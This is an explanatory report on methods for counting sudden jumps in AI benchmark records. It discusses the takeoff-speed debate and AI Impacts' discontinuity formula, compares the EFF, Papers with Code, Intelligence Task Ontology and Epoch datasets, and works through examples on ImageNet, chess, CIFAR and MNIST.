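# Counting sudden jumps in large collections of AI benchmark results

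## Why people count sudden jumps in AI performance

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. It might consist of 500 mathematics questions, scored by the percentage answered correctly. Suppose one system scores 40% in January 2020, and later systems score 38% in June 2020, 46% in January 2021, 52% in January 2022 and 79% in January 2023. Every score except the 38% is a record, often called the state of the art or SOTA. The records and their dates form the benchmark's trajectory. Here the record rose by 6 points a year for two years and then by 27 points in one year. A jump is a new record that is much higher than earlier progress would predict.

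A single benchmark can show that sudden jumps happen, but measuring how often they happen requires many benchmarks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the website Papers with Code and the research group Epoch AI have each collected large numbers of benchmark results, which makes it possible to count jumps. Much of the interest in counting them comes from a long dispute about how very capable AI would arrive.

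### Gradual or abrupt arrival

The dispute over sudden jumps concerns the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, explains that a large jump on the way to AGI could give one company or state a decisive advantage over everyone else, or make the outcome depend on a single deployment. Jumps also matter to forecasters. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list the speed of capability gain among three questions that divide experts on AGI. They note that extending a trend line assumes continuity, so the method cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

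The best-known case for a gradual arrival of powerful AI is "Takeoff speeds", a 2018 post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He forecasts that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He argues that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, so a somewhat weaker system should come before a transformative one, and that a system only slightly weaker would have almost as large an effect. The world would then be changing very fast before the most powerful systems existed, though perhaps for only a few years. Christiano thinks this reasoning has a good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception, but he does not treat the conclusion as settled. According to Scott Alexander's account of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano puts the chance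 of an abrupt takeoff at about one in three.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, think that AI will probably cross critical thresholds. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* they accept that some measures of AI progress rise smoothly but deny that this is reassuring. Adding uranium to a nuclear pile smoothly raises the number of new neutrons that each neutron produces, but the reaction goes from dying out to running away when that number passes one. Similarly, our ancestors' brains grew in small steps, and the human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's with much the same gross anatomy, yet only humans went to the moon. Yudkowsky also disputes Christiano's second premise, arguing that an earlier system may share 95% of a later one's technology but have much less than a tenth of its effect.

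Christiano and AI Impacts both answer the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution did not select chimpanzees for science or engineering, whereas AI developers try to make every system useful, so useful intermediate systems should exist. Yudkowsky replies that evolution still came across a small design change that opened up many new skills at once, which suggests that AI developers could too. AI Impacts also makes an economic argument about thresholds in general. If a gun that fired at just over 500 metres per second were worth a hundred times as much as a slightly slower one, manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to make it. The speed of guns might then jump while their value for money hardly changed. AI Impacts presents this as theory, with some support from nuclear weapons, whose explosive power per unit of weight jumped while their cost-effectiveness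 did not clearly jump.

Counting benchmark jumps can inform only part of this disagreement. If records were often far above their trends, that would weaken the expectation that a slightly weaker system always comes before a stronger one. A low count would give Christiano only limited support, because Yudkowsky and Soares already accept that measured quantities can rise smoothly on the way to a threshold.

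Evidence from recent systems has not settled the matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how language models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, and adds that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) looked for sudden change in ordinary office work by having experienced workers grade the answers of 41 language models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task. They found that 60% of the answers were usable without edits, and that a tenfold increase in the length of the task lowered that rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. When success falls this slowly with task length, a better model improves a little on almost everything, whereas a steep fall would mean that it suddenly masters tasks of a certain length.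 The leading models of 2025 improved on those of 2023 and 2024 by about the same amount on short and long tasks. This is good evidence that recent gains were broad, but a comparison of two groups of models a year or so apart provides little evidence about how often rare leaps occur.

### A count from the history of technology

AI Impacts approached the dispute by asking how often other technologies had jumped. The answer would provide a base rate, which is how often to expect jumps in AI before considering what is special about it. Later counts of AI jumps are modeled on its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020).

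The study defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would lead one to expect, and measures its size by how many years early the progress came:

discontinuity in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed

In AI Impacts' example, a technology had been improving by 2 units a year and last measured 600 units five years ago. A new development now reaches 800 units. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and subtracting the five years that have passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. This counts as "moderate", because AI Impacts uses that term for discontinuities of 10 to 100 years and "large" for those of at least 100. It subtracts elapsed time so that a technology that stands still for a century and then makes up the whole century's expected progress at once has a discontinuity of zero.

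On the mathematics benchmark above, the jump from 52% to 79% equals four and a half years of progress at 6 points a year. One year had passed, so by the formula the result came three and a half years early. Even a perfect score would have come only seven years early, so thresholds that suit ships and bridges can be out of reach on a benchmark where scores stop at 100%.

Estimating the past rate of progress takes the most judgement. AI Impacts (2019) explains that researchers decided at each data point whether progress so far looked linear or exponential and which stretch of history was relevant, then averaged the progress between the first and last points of that stretch. The choice of curve can greatly change the result. The steamship *Great Eastern* of the 1850s was about 400 years ahead of its time if one expects ship size to grow linearly or exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead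 if one expects it to follow the steeper hyperbola along which British warships had been growing.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) therefore has a further category, "robust", for discontinuities that a researcher judged to be clear departures from a well-established trend. Sparse or noisy data can put a point a century ahead of the best-fitting line without surprising anyone, as happened with estimates of book production that came only once or twice a century. The first nuclear weapons were clearly robust. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half to twice the power of TNT by weight, and in 1945 they reached about 4,500 times. The label depends on the judgement of one researcher, Katja Grace, who published her individual decisions. She expected that more checking might change one or two entries on the list of large robust events and would be surprised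 if it added or removed more than three.

The study covered 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the temperature of superconductors.

| | At least 10 years | At least 100 years | At least 100 years and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 (53%) | 15 (39%) | 12 (32%) |

On average, 1.4% of the new data points in a trend were large robust discontinuities. These points accounted for about 14% of all the progress. The 14 large robust cases came from only ten events, because one event can move several measures. For example, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, broke the trend for both passengers and military payloads. The problem is worse for AI benchmarks, since a single new model can set records on many of them on the same day. Treating those records as independent makes a count look more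 certain than it is.

AI Impacts describes its percentages as a loose upper bound on how common discontinuities are in similar trends. The researchers collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have progressed abruptly by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty on their website and searching for images of abrupt graphs. They then chose areas and measures in which they hoped to find discontinuities, so their sample should contain more of them than an ordinary one. The bound is loose partly because they examined some trends for only a short part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period.

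The number of discontinuities also varied with the kind of measure. The 16 trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Benchmark scores seem closer to what AI Impacts calls performance measures, which roughly capture the point of an activity. The six product trends of that type averaged 0.3 discontinuities each and had no large ones. The sample is small, but this result is a reason not to apply the 53% to AI.

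Even so, Grace wrote that the study's results suggested jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not common. AI Impacts had earlier called their base rate extremely low. Some of the jumps had turned up where nobody was particularly looking for them.

### A less selected sample

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had also investigated some of AI Impacts' cases, tried to estimate how often discontinuities occur, using a list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. Sempere took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology and read mostly their Wikipedia entries. Nineteen appeared to have had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the discontinuities, or 24% of the list, seemed big. Sempere supposed that a third of those twelve would prove large and robust, in AI Impacts' sense, on closer investigation. That leaves 4 technologies in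 50, or 8%, which Sempere rounded to about 10%.

The one-third assumption has a little support. AI Impacts had also studied eight of the 50 technologies, and had found large robust discontinuities in three of them. The rest depends on quick personal judgement, and Sempere warned that someone interested in discontinuities might see too many. Sempere also thought that AI Impacts' test of robustness was too strict, because it excludes probable jumps that lack good surviving data, such as the fall in book prices after printing arrived in Europe.

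Sempere's exercise supports the direction of AI Impacts' warning, but the fall from 32% to 8% is not the exact effect of removing selection. AI Impacts counted trends in particular measurements, while Sempere counted whole technologies, each of which could contain many such trends. Some selection also remains, because Wikipedia's editors list inventions that people remember. For AI, Sempere raised the chance of a large robust discontinuity to perhaps 30%, based on forecasting experience rather than a formal derivation.

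Neither investigation contains much about AI. AI Impacts examined only two AI trends, chess and image recognition, and found no ten-year discontinuity in either. Grace ended with open questions, including what a more random sample of trends would look like and how the sizes of all steps, including small ones, are distributed. A large collection of benchmark results can help answer both. Its compilers mostly wanted to follow progress or compare systems, so they were reasonably likely to include unremarkable trends. The collection also keeps ordinary records alongside spectacular ones, and both are needed to calculate what share of records are jumps. The compilers still choose what to record, so the collection is not a random sample, but it is less selected than a list of famous inventions.

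### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The share of trajectories that contain a jump is usually much higher than the share of record results that are jumps. In AI Impacts' data, 32% of trajectories contain a large robust discontinuity, but only 1.4% of record results are large robust discontinuities. The gap arises because a single jump among many records is enough for a trajectory to count. If each new record had an independent 1.4% chance of being a jump, about 7% of trajectories with five new records would contain at least one, compared with about half of trajectories with fifty. Two collections whose records are equally likely to be jumps can therefore report very different shares of trajectories with jumps because one follows its benchmarks for longer. The share of records is the better guide to whether the next record will be a jump.

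A change of pace is a lasting change in the yearly rate of progress. If progress on the mathematics benchmark had returned to 6 points a year after the score of 79%, that score would have been a jump without a change of pace. If the record had instead climbed by 12 points every year from 2022, to 64%, 76% and 88%, the pace would have doubled, but the first of those results would have come only one year early by the old trend. The land speed record's rate of improvement went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, yet AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years when it measured against linear progress across all the records.

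Sharp changes in the pace of progress often coincide with sudden jumps. Fifteen of AI Impacts' 38 trends had a fairly sharp change of pace at some point, and in 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a jump is also a warning that further fast progress may follow.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Progress can accelerate in this way without adding any sudden jumps to a count. Benchmarks can also saturate, which means that top scores get so close to the ceiling that they no longer separate systems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) cautions that when several benchmarks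 saturate in quick succession, this does not necessarily show that progress has sped up, because scores alone do not reveal the benchmarks' relative difficulty.

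## Choosing a collection of benchmark results

Counting jumps requires a list of dated scores and knowing whether higher or lower scores are better. The list also has to be long, because most results do not set records. In one table for CIFAR-10, a benchmark on which systems sort small photographs into ten categories, only ten of the 56 results from 2011 to 2018 set records, counting the first result.

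The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights organisation, compiled that table for the oldest of the three main collections. Papers with Code later gathered far more results, and a research team in Vienna cleaned up its data to make the Intelligence Task Ontology. Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub covers fewer benchmarks, but Epoch tests many of the models itself.

### The EFF's AI Progress Measurement

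When the EFF launched AI Progress Measurement in June 2017, it complained that there was no good single place to look up the best results in machine learning. Its interest was mainly in policy, and it wanted to know which types of AI already called for work on legal, political and safety questions.

*AI Progress Measurement (Archived)* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) arranges its data in three levels. A "problem" is an ability that a system might learn, such as classifying images, and it can contain narrower problems. A "metric" is one way of measuring progress on a problem, usually the score on a particular dataset. A "measurement" is the score that one system achieved on one metric at a particular time. The record measurements on a metric therefore form one trajectory. Some benchmarks have two metrics, such as the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which has one score for exactly matching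 answers and another that gives credit for partial overlap. A good system tends to set records on both, so a careful count would use only one.

Eckersley and Nasser typed in many results by hand. They also wrote scrapers, small programs that extract data from web pages or pasted tables, to collect vision results from a website by Rodrigo Benenson and Atari scores from research papers. They acknowledge drawing on several earlier lists, including a collection by Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, Sarah Constantin's survey of performance trends, the Swedish Computer Chess Association's history of chess programs, and a study of algorithmic progress by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. Anyone could add results through the code-sharing site GitHub, under instructions to concentrate on those at or near the best of their time, which suits a count of records.

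The final version contains 58 problems, 135 metrics and 1,745 measurements, or about 13 measurements per metric. Of the metrics, 57 are scores on individual Atari video games. Papers often report many of these games together, so a simple count of jumps might describe Atari research more than AI as a whole. It would be sensible to report the Atari games separately. 34 of the 58 problems have no metric, including exploring safely and avoiding unwanted side effects.

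The collection also needs some cleaning. An earlier version, Eckersley and Nasser's *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, listed the Atari game Pitfall! twice under two spellings. The final version corrects this, but other problems remain:

- Eckersley and Nasser did not carefully check their first hundred or so entries for papers whose later revisions improved on the original score. Pairing a revised score with the original date makes a result look earlier than it was, which can turn ordinary progress into an apparent jump.
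- Many older entries carry the date 1 July, apparently because the compilers knew only the year. Such a date can be wrong by six months in either direction.
- The table for ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, still includes an entry from April 2015 with the label "withdrawn". Its error rate of 4.58% would count as a record unless the user removed it.

The EFF has since archived the project, with a notice that it has not been updated since 2017, although the CIFAR-10 table includes a result from February 2018. The data are still available as a JSON file, which most programming languages can read. Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of jumps in these data. Such a count would be feasible, since one person could check every trajectory against the original papers.

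### Papers with Code

Papers with Code began in 2018 as a community website that linked machine learning papers to their code. It also arranged the papers' results into leaderboards, which rank systems by their scores on a benchmark. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) reports that the site joined Facebook AI in 2019 with assurances that it would remain "neutral, open and free".

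Some results on Papers with Code came from software that extracted tables from preprints, and others were entered by volunteers, who could add results from anyone's paper. The site also imported existing lists with a program called *sota extractor*. The program's documented sources include the EFF's data, a collection of results in language processing, and the official leaderboards of several benchmarks. A jump that appears in both the EFF's data and Papers with Code may therefore be a single entry that was copied, so the second appearance does not count as independent confirmation.

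Each task in the data, such as image classification, contains datasets, and each dataset has a table with one row per system. A row gives the system's name, paper, scores and, where available, the paper's date. The format has no field for whether a higher or lower score is better. A program that treated higher scores as better would find no progress on a benchmark where the error rate fell steadily from 20% to 5%, and would count any unusually bad result as a new record.

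Papers with Code closed in July 2025, according to the online course provider Coursera, but copies of its benchmark results are still public. They are in the *paperswithcode Archive* on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The archive has five sets of data, including 576,000 papers, 300,000 links between papers and code, and the evaluation tables that hold the benchmark results. Hugging Face describes the files as coming from the end of July, and Papers with Code used to regenerate its data every day, so the copies should be close to the site's final state. López-Moreno and colleagues describe the information lost in the closure, including historical benchmark tables, as not fully recoverable, but this is too pessimistic for the purpose of counting jumps. The evaluation tables have only about 2,250 rows, but each row is probably a whole task with its datasets and results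 nested inside it.

The Papers with Code website is gone, along with the community that added results and could correct mistakes. Hugging Face announced that it would continue the initiative on its own platform. However, López-Moreno and colleagues point out that its leaderboards require models to be publicly available there and to work with its evaluation tools, whereas Papers with Code accepted results from any platform. These leaderboards therefore miss many records, because they leave out every model whose developer does not release it for download.

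In May 2026 Niels Rogge, an engineer at Hugging Face, revived Papers with Code at a new web address. A week later, in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (2026), Rogge reported that the site had about 3,000 evaluation results, starting with those for models that Hugging Face's own software supports. When someone submits a paper, AI fills in its tasks, code and results. The site was still running in August, when Rogge described its search engine in *How Hugging Face Inference Endpoints, Jobs, and Buckets Power Search* (2026).

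Joining the new data directly to the archive would be risky. Suppose a benchmark's record stood at 60% in July 2025 and rose to 65%, 70% and 75% over the following year, but the revived site contained only the last of these. The joined data would show one step of 15 points instead of three steps of 5. The formula for discontinuity in years would partly correct for this by subtracting the time that had passed, but a count based on the size of each step would not.

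### The Intelligence Task Ontology

The raw Papers with Code data are hard to analyse because people described the same things in different ways. *A curated, ontology-based, large-scale knowledge graph of artificial intelligence tasks and benchmarks* (Blagec, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2021) reports more than 800 different strings for metric names, including over 60 variations on a single metric in some cases. If a program treats two spellings of "accuracy" as separate metrics, it splits one trajectory in two. Each half then lacks some of the intermediate records, so ordinary progress can look like a large step.

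The team at the Medical University of Vienna imported the data with a script, and two experts then spent several months organising them by hand. They sorted the metrics into a hierarchy of standard names, so a user can decide once for each standard metric whether higher or lower is better. They also sorted the tasks into 1,100 categories under 16 main headings, such as vision, audio and natural language processing (NLP), which deals with human language. A category can have more than one parent. Answering questions about images, for instance, belongs to both vision and NLP, so anyone who adds up jumps by field has to avoid counting the jumps in that category twice.

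The Intelligence Task Ontology is a structured set of categories and the relations between them. Its first version contains 26,495 results on 3,633 benchmark datasets, from 7,649 papers published between 2000 and August 2021. Each result connects a system to a dataset, a task and a score. For example, one result records the score of the language model DeBERTa-1.5B on Words in Context, a test of whether a system can tell which sense of a word a sentence uses.

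The ontology is free to download as a single file in OWL, a format for describing categories and relations. This is less convenient than a spreadsheet because users need a specialised query language or a Python library to extract the results. However, Blagec and colleagues provide example programs, including some for extracting trajectories.

The number of results per dataset varies widely around the average of about seven. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) analysed a later version of the data, which ran to the middle of 2022 and covered 3,765 vision and language benchmarks. Only 1,935 of these, or 51%, had results from at least three different dates. Finding a jump requires at least three, two to establish a rate of progress and a third to compare with it, so about half of the benchmarks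 cannot be used. Even three dates are not enough if the later results do not set records.

The remaining benchmarks are not typical. Ott and colleagues found that, across all the datasets in Papers with Code, the most popular 10% in language and 5% in vision appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. Long trajectories will come disproportionately from these popular benchmarks, where many teams compete and each improvement may be small. The record on a neglected benchmark might instead stay flat for years because nobody is working on it, then jump when someone tries a method already standard elsewhere.

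A count from these data also mostly describes the years when deep learning, the training of large neural networks, spread through the field. The ontology goes back to 2000, but the number of benchmarks started to rise only in 2013, and the number with new results peaked in 2020, at 432 in language and 1,100 in vision. Ott and colleagues call Papers with Code by far the largest dataset of AI benchmark results but acknowledge that it is incomplete. It may hold only about a third of record results.

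The ontology's data is cleaner, but the archive's is more recent. The archive extends about three years beyond the version that Ott and colleagues used, and those years include the spread of general-purpose chatbots. A researcher who needs results from those years could apply the ontology's standard metric names to the archive, but would have to sort any newer names by hand.

### Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub

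Epoch AI launched its Benchmarking Hub on 27 November 2024. Epoch AI (2024) explained that people in the field often relied on AI companies' claims about their own models, and that it wanted to offer independent, standardised tests. The hub started with two benchmarks. GPQA Diamond contains difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and MATH Level 5 contains the hardest questions from a set of school mathematics competition problems.

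Epoch AI rebuilt the system a few months later. *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) describes a database that stores the prompt, the model's answer and the score for every question, as well as the average. It also links each test to information about the model, such as its developer, release date and sometimes an estimate of the computing power used to train it. If a record looks suspiciously high, a user can often read the answers behind it. With Papers with Code, a user can normally only go back to the original paper and its code.

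The hub has since grown a good deal. Epoch AI currently uses 59 of its benchmarks and 264 models, all from 2023 or later, to calculate the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for each model. The benchmarks fall into three groups by the source of their results:

- Epoch runs 13 itself, including GPQA Diamond, a set of chess puzzles and the very difficult mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.
- Another 32 come from outside leaderboards, such as Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-2.
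- For the remaining 14, mostly older benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K, Epoch uses scores that developers reported.

The hub contains somewhat more results, because the index leaves out models from before 2023 and models with fewer than four scores. The number of distinct benchmarks is slightly lower than 59, because FrontierMath accounts for four of them, with an old and a new version of each of its two parts. According to Epoch, 43% of the problems in the old version of one part are faulty, and 40% in the other. A trajectory should not combine scores from the old and new versions, because changing the questions could produce a jump even if the models stayed the same.

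A score can depend as much on who ran the test as on which model was tested. Anthropic reported that the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024 scored 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI ran the same benchmark 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. It attributes such gaps to differences in how people run the tests, such as the wording of the prompt. A trajectory that switched from Epoch's own results to a developer's figure for the next model could therefore show a ten-point jump that never happened. The hub records where each outside result came from, so users can keep the sources separate.

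Epoch's own tests reduce this problem by using the same settings for every model, but formatting errors can still distort the scores. On GPQA Diamond, three small models scored between 13% and 15%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because they often failed to put their answers in the required format. A successor that only learned the format would gain about ten points. This probably has little effect on records, which better models set, but it could mislead someone studying the progress of small models.

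Epoch's choice of benchmarks and models also affects any count of jumps. It picked its first benchmarks partly because leading models had not yet saturated them, and it has added harder ones as scores rose. Such benchmarks have more room for a large step than ones near their ceiling, so they may show more jumps than a random selection. For outside benchmarks, Epoch prefers rigorous tests that researchers often cite, that reflect economically valuable work and that would cost too much for it to run. Among models, it prioritizes major releases from the leading companies, which are the most likely to set records. It cannot test systems that companies use only internally, so its own runs would miss any jump in those systems.

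The data are available as CSV files or through a Python library. One of the library's example programs tracks the best model on a benchmark over time, which is the record needed to count jumps. Epoch's own data are free to reuse with credit, while results from outside sources keep their original licences. The hub is the only one of the older collections that is still growing, because Epoch still maintains it. The funding comes mainly from philanthropic grants and donations.

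### Many benchmarks or the same models

Papers with Code covers many benchmarks, with different systems on each. A team that publishes a method for recognising pedestrians, for example, reports results on a few benchmarks of its choice, and the next record on one of them may come from a different team with an unrelated method. Epoch tracks the same general models across far fewer benchmarks, so its data resemble a grid of models and benchmarks. Many cells are empty, but most models have results on several benchmarks. The EFF's collection is closer to Papers with Code, except on the Atari games, where the same systems appear repeatedly.

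Multiple records set by the same model are a bigger problem in Epoch's data than in Papers with Code. If 20 benchmarks each have one jump, the jumps in Papers with Code might come from nearly 20 separate advances, although a broadly useful language model can also set records on many benchmarks there. In Epoch's data, all 20 might come from a single release. A count should therefore give the number of models responsible as well as the number of record results.

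Epoch's grid also makes it possible to check whether a new model that is far above the trend on one benchmark is above the trend on others. A leap on most of them suggests a general improvement rather than something peculiar to one test, such as training on similar questions. Papers with Code rarely allows this comparison, because few of its systems have results on a wide range of tasks.

Papers with Code and Epoch also date results differently. Papers with Code dates a result by its paper, so a trajectory cannot begin until someone publishes a score on the benchmark. Epoch dates each score by the model's release. It can test a 2023 model in 2025 and place the result in 2023, which extends the trajectory backwards and gives a better idea of earlier progress. This only works for models that are still available to test.

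No collection can replace the others, so the best choice depends on the question. Papers with Code and Epoch have complementary strengths and overlap only briefly, from 2023 to July 2025. A difference between their jump rates could reflect a change in AI over time, a difference between specialised systems and general models, or the choice of benchmarks.

| Collection | Contents | Questions it can help answer |
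|---|---|---|
| EFF AI Progress Measurement | 1,745 results on 135 metrics, almost all up to 2017 | Did records jump in the early years of deep learning? How far does the answer depend on the method, when one person can check every entry? |
| Papers with Code archive | Leaderboards for a very wide range of tasks, up to July 2025 | How often did records jump on specialised tasks, including in the years after 2022? |
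| Intelligence Task Ontology | 26,495 results on 3,633 datasets, from 2000 to August 2021 in the first version | How often do records jump across many tasks? Do fields such as vision and language differ? |
| Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub | At least 59 benchmarks and 264 models, mostly since 2023 | Was a new general model above the trend on many benchmarks at once? Has the pace of progress changed recently? |

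## Measuring a jump, with a count on four image-recognition benchmarks

The EFF's tables are small enough to work through by hand, so they are useful for trying the formula for discontinuity in years on real AI scores. The result often depends on choices that look minor, such as the scale used for the scores or the year the earlier trend begins.

### The calculation step by step

1. Sort the results by date and keep only the records. If several records fall on the same day, keep the best.
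2. Choose a scale, such as the error rate or its logarithm.
3. Work out the past yearly rate of progress on that scale, up to the last record before the new one.
4. Divide the new record's gain by that rate. This gives the gain in years of progress.
5. Subtract the time that has passed since the last record.
6. Compare the answer with a threshold, such as two years or ten.

*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, from AI Impacts, leaves many of the decisions to a researcher's case-by-case judgment. The researcher leaves out points for which older data are probably missing, and treats a trend as exponential when it is unclear whether it is exponential or linear. After one surprisingly fast result, the researcher keeps the old rate of progress, but two in a row start a new, faster trend.

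Nobody could make these judgements for thousands of trajectories, and two researchers might disagree about the same one. A count across many benchmarks therefore needs a rule that a program can apply. The simplest is to take the average rate between the first record and the last one before the new result:

past yearly rate = (last record − first record) ÷ years between them

The third record on each benchmark is the earliest that can be a jump.

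### AlexNet

From 2010 to 2017 the ImageNet contest compared systems that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Each system made five guesses about an image, and the error rate was the share of images for which all five were wrong (Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Eckersley and Nasser give the winners' error rates as 28.19% in 2010, 25.77% in 2011 and 16.42% in 2012. The 2012 winner was AlexNet, a University of Toronto neural network with 60 million parameters.

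The error rate fell by 2.42 percentage points between the first and second contests and by 9.35 points between the second and third. At 2.42 points a year, a fall of 9.35 points would take 3.9 years. It took one year, so AlexNet came 2.9 years early.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* uses two other scales. The first is the logarithm of the error rate, on which equal percentage cuts in error count as equal progress, so going from 20% to 10% equals going from 2% to 1%. The second is 1 divided by the error rate, which is the number of images per mistake. It rose from 3.5 to 3.9 and then to 6.1.

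| Scale | Gain, 2010–2011 | Gain, 2011–2012 | Gain in years of progress | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (points) | 2.42 | 9.35 | 3.9 | 2.9 years |
| Natural log of error | 0.090 | 0.451 | 5.0 | 4.0 years |
| Inverse of error | 0.333 | 2.209 | 6.6 | 5.6 years |

These match AI Impacts' figures of 3, 4 and 6 years. AI Impacts prefers the log and the inverse because cutting an error rate from 50% to 49% is probably easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%. On all three scales, AlexNet falls well short of the ten years AI Impacts requires.

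The calculation treats the contests as exactly a year apart. By the EFF's dates, the first two were almost 14 months apart and the next two slightly less than 12. Using the exact dates lowers the earlier rate of progress and raises the results to 3.5, 4.8 and 6.7 years.

A bigger weakness is that the earlier trend consists of a single step. AlexNet is 2.9 years early on the raw error rate, but it would be 6.3 years early if the 2011 winner had scored one point worse, and only 1.4 if that winner had scored one point better. A one-point difference is quite possible, because the organisers changed the categories in both 2011 and 2012. Russakovsky and colleagues consider the years comparable, since the number of categories and the amount of training data stayed the same. However, the team that won in 2011 with an error of 25.8% entered again in 2012, with some new members, and got 27.1%. The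 2012 test may have been slightly harder, in which case the figures understate AlexNet's lead. Sampling error in AlexNet's score hardly matters, because its 99.9% confidence interval runs only from 16.0% to 16.8%.

Russakovsky and colleagues call 2012 a turning point for large-scale object recognition, and other observers have called AlexNet a discontinuity. Both views are compatible with AI Impacts' finding, because a result can be well above its trend without being ten years ahead of it. Part of what these observers noticed was also faster improvement. The winning error rate fell by about 7.5% a year before AlexNet and by about 34% a year from 2012 to 2017, when the contest's classification track ended.

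In hindsight, AlexNet's step looks fairly ordinary. Compared with the average rate of progress on log error from 2010 to 2017, it came only about three months early. The error rate fell faster between the 2013 and 2014 contests, and between the 2014 and 2015 contests, than it had with AlexNet. AlexNet was a surprise because progress had been slow before it. Counting how often forecasters would have been surprised therefore requires using only the data available at the time, as the formula does. A single line drawn through the entire history can hide a jump that began a faster trend.

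### Computer chess

Chess is the other AI trend in AI Impacts' study, and it has a much longer history. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against one another and gives each an Elo rating based on its results and the strength of its opponents. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* covers the best rating from 1984 to 2018. The largest discontinuity, in 2008, was about four years.

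The EFF's copy of these ratings gives the same result. The best rating rose from 1631 at the end of 1984 to 2935 at the end of 2007, about 57 points a year. By the end of 2008 it was 3238. That 303-point gain equals 5.3 years of progress at the earlier rate, so that rating came 4.3 years early.

Some of the gain came from hardware. The association started using a faster computer at about the time a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The average program on the list gained 120 points when the computer changed. Without those 120 points, the discontinuity would be about 2.2 years.

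The EFF's table also contains ratings from other sources, and including them changes the answer. It lists a rating of 2725 for Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, and cites the question-and-answer site Quora. The association's best rating at that point was 2337, so Deep Blue would be a jump of about six years. Including a 2006 rating of 2995 from another list would shrink the 2008 jump to 1.2 years. Elo ratings from different groups of players are not directly comparable, so neither calculation is reliable. AI Impacts avoided the problem by using only the Swedish list.

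### Four benchmarks under the same rule

The EFF's tables for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST allow the same calculation. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories instead of ten, and MNIST consists of handwritten digits. The figures below use log error, exact dates and the average rate since the first record. They cover results up to 2017 and leave out the withdrawn ImageNet entry.

| Benchmark | Records | Records that could be jumps | Largest discontinuity | Next largest |
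|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 8 | 6 | 4.8 years (October 2012) | 0.9 years |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | 7 | 0.7 years (September 2014) | 0.6 years |
| CIFAR-100 | 9 | 7 | 2.3 years (September 2014) | 0.4 years |
| MNIST | 6 | 4 | 4.6 years (June 2012) | 0.0 years |

**CIFAR-10** has no jump of even one year, but the largest improvement in its table cannot count as one because only one record precedes it, so there is no earlier rate to compare it with. In that improvement, the error fell from 20% in July 2011 to 11.21% in June 2012. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012), which reported the 11.21%, lists a previous best of 18.50% that the EFF's table lacks. If that result had been dated halfway between the other two, the fall to 11.21% would have been a jump of 2.6 years.

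**CIFAR-100** had a clearer trend. Its lowest reported error fell from 45.77% in June 2012 to 34.57% in July 2014, with four records in between. In September 2014 it dropped to 24.30%, which equals 2.6 years of progress at the earlier rate. Less than three months had passed since the previous record, so the result came 2.3 years ahead of the trend. The next record took more than 15 months and improved the error by only 0.02 points. By then the lead over the old trend had shrunk to about one year, so the jump did not lead to a lasting increase in the rate of progress.

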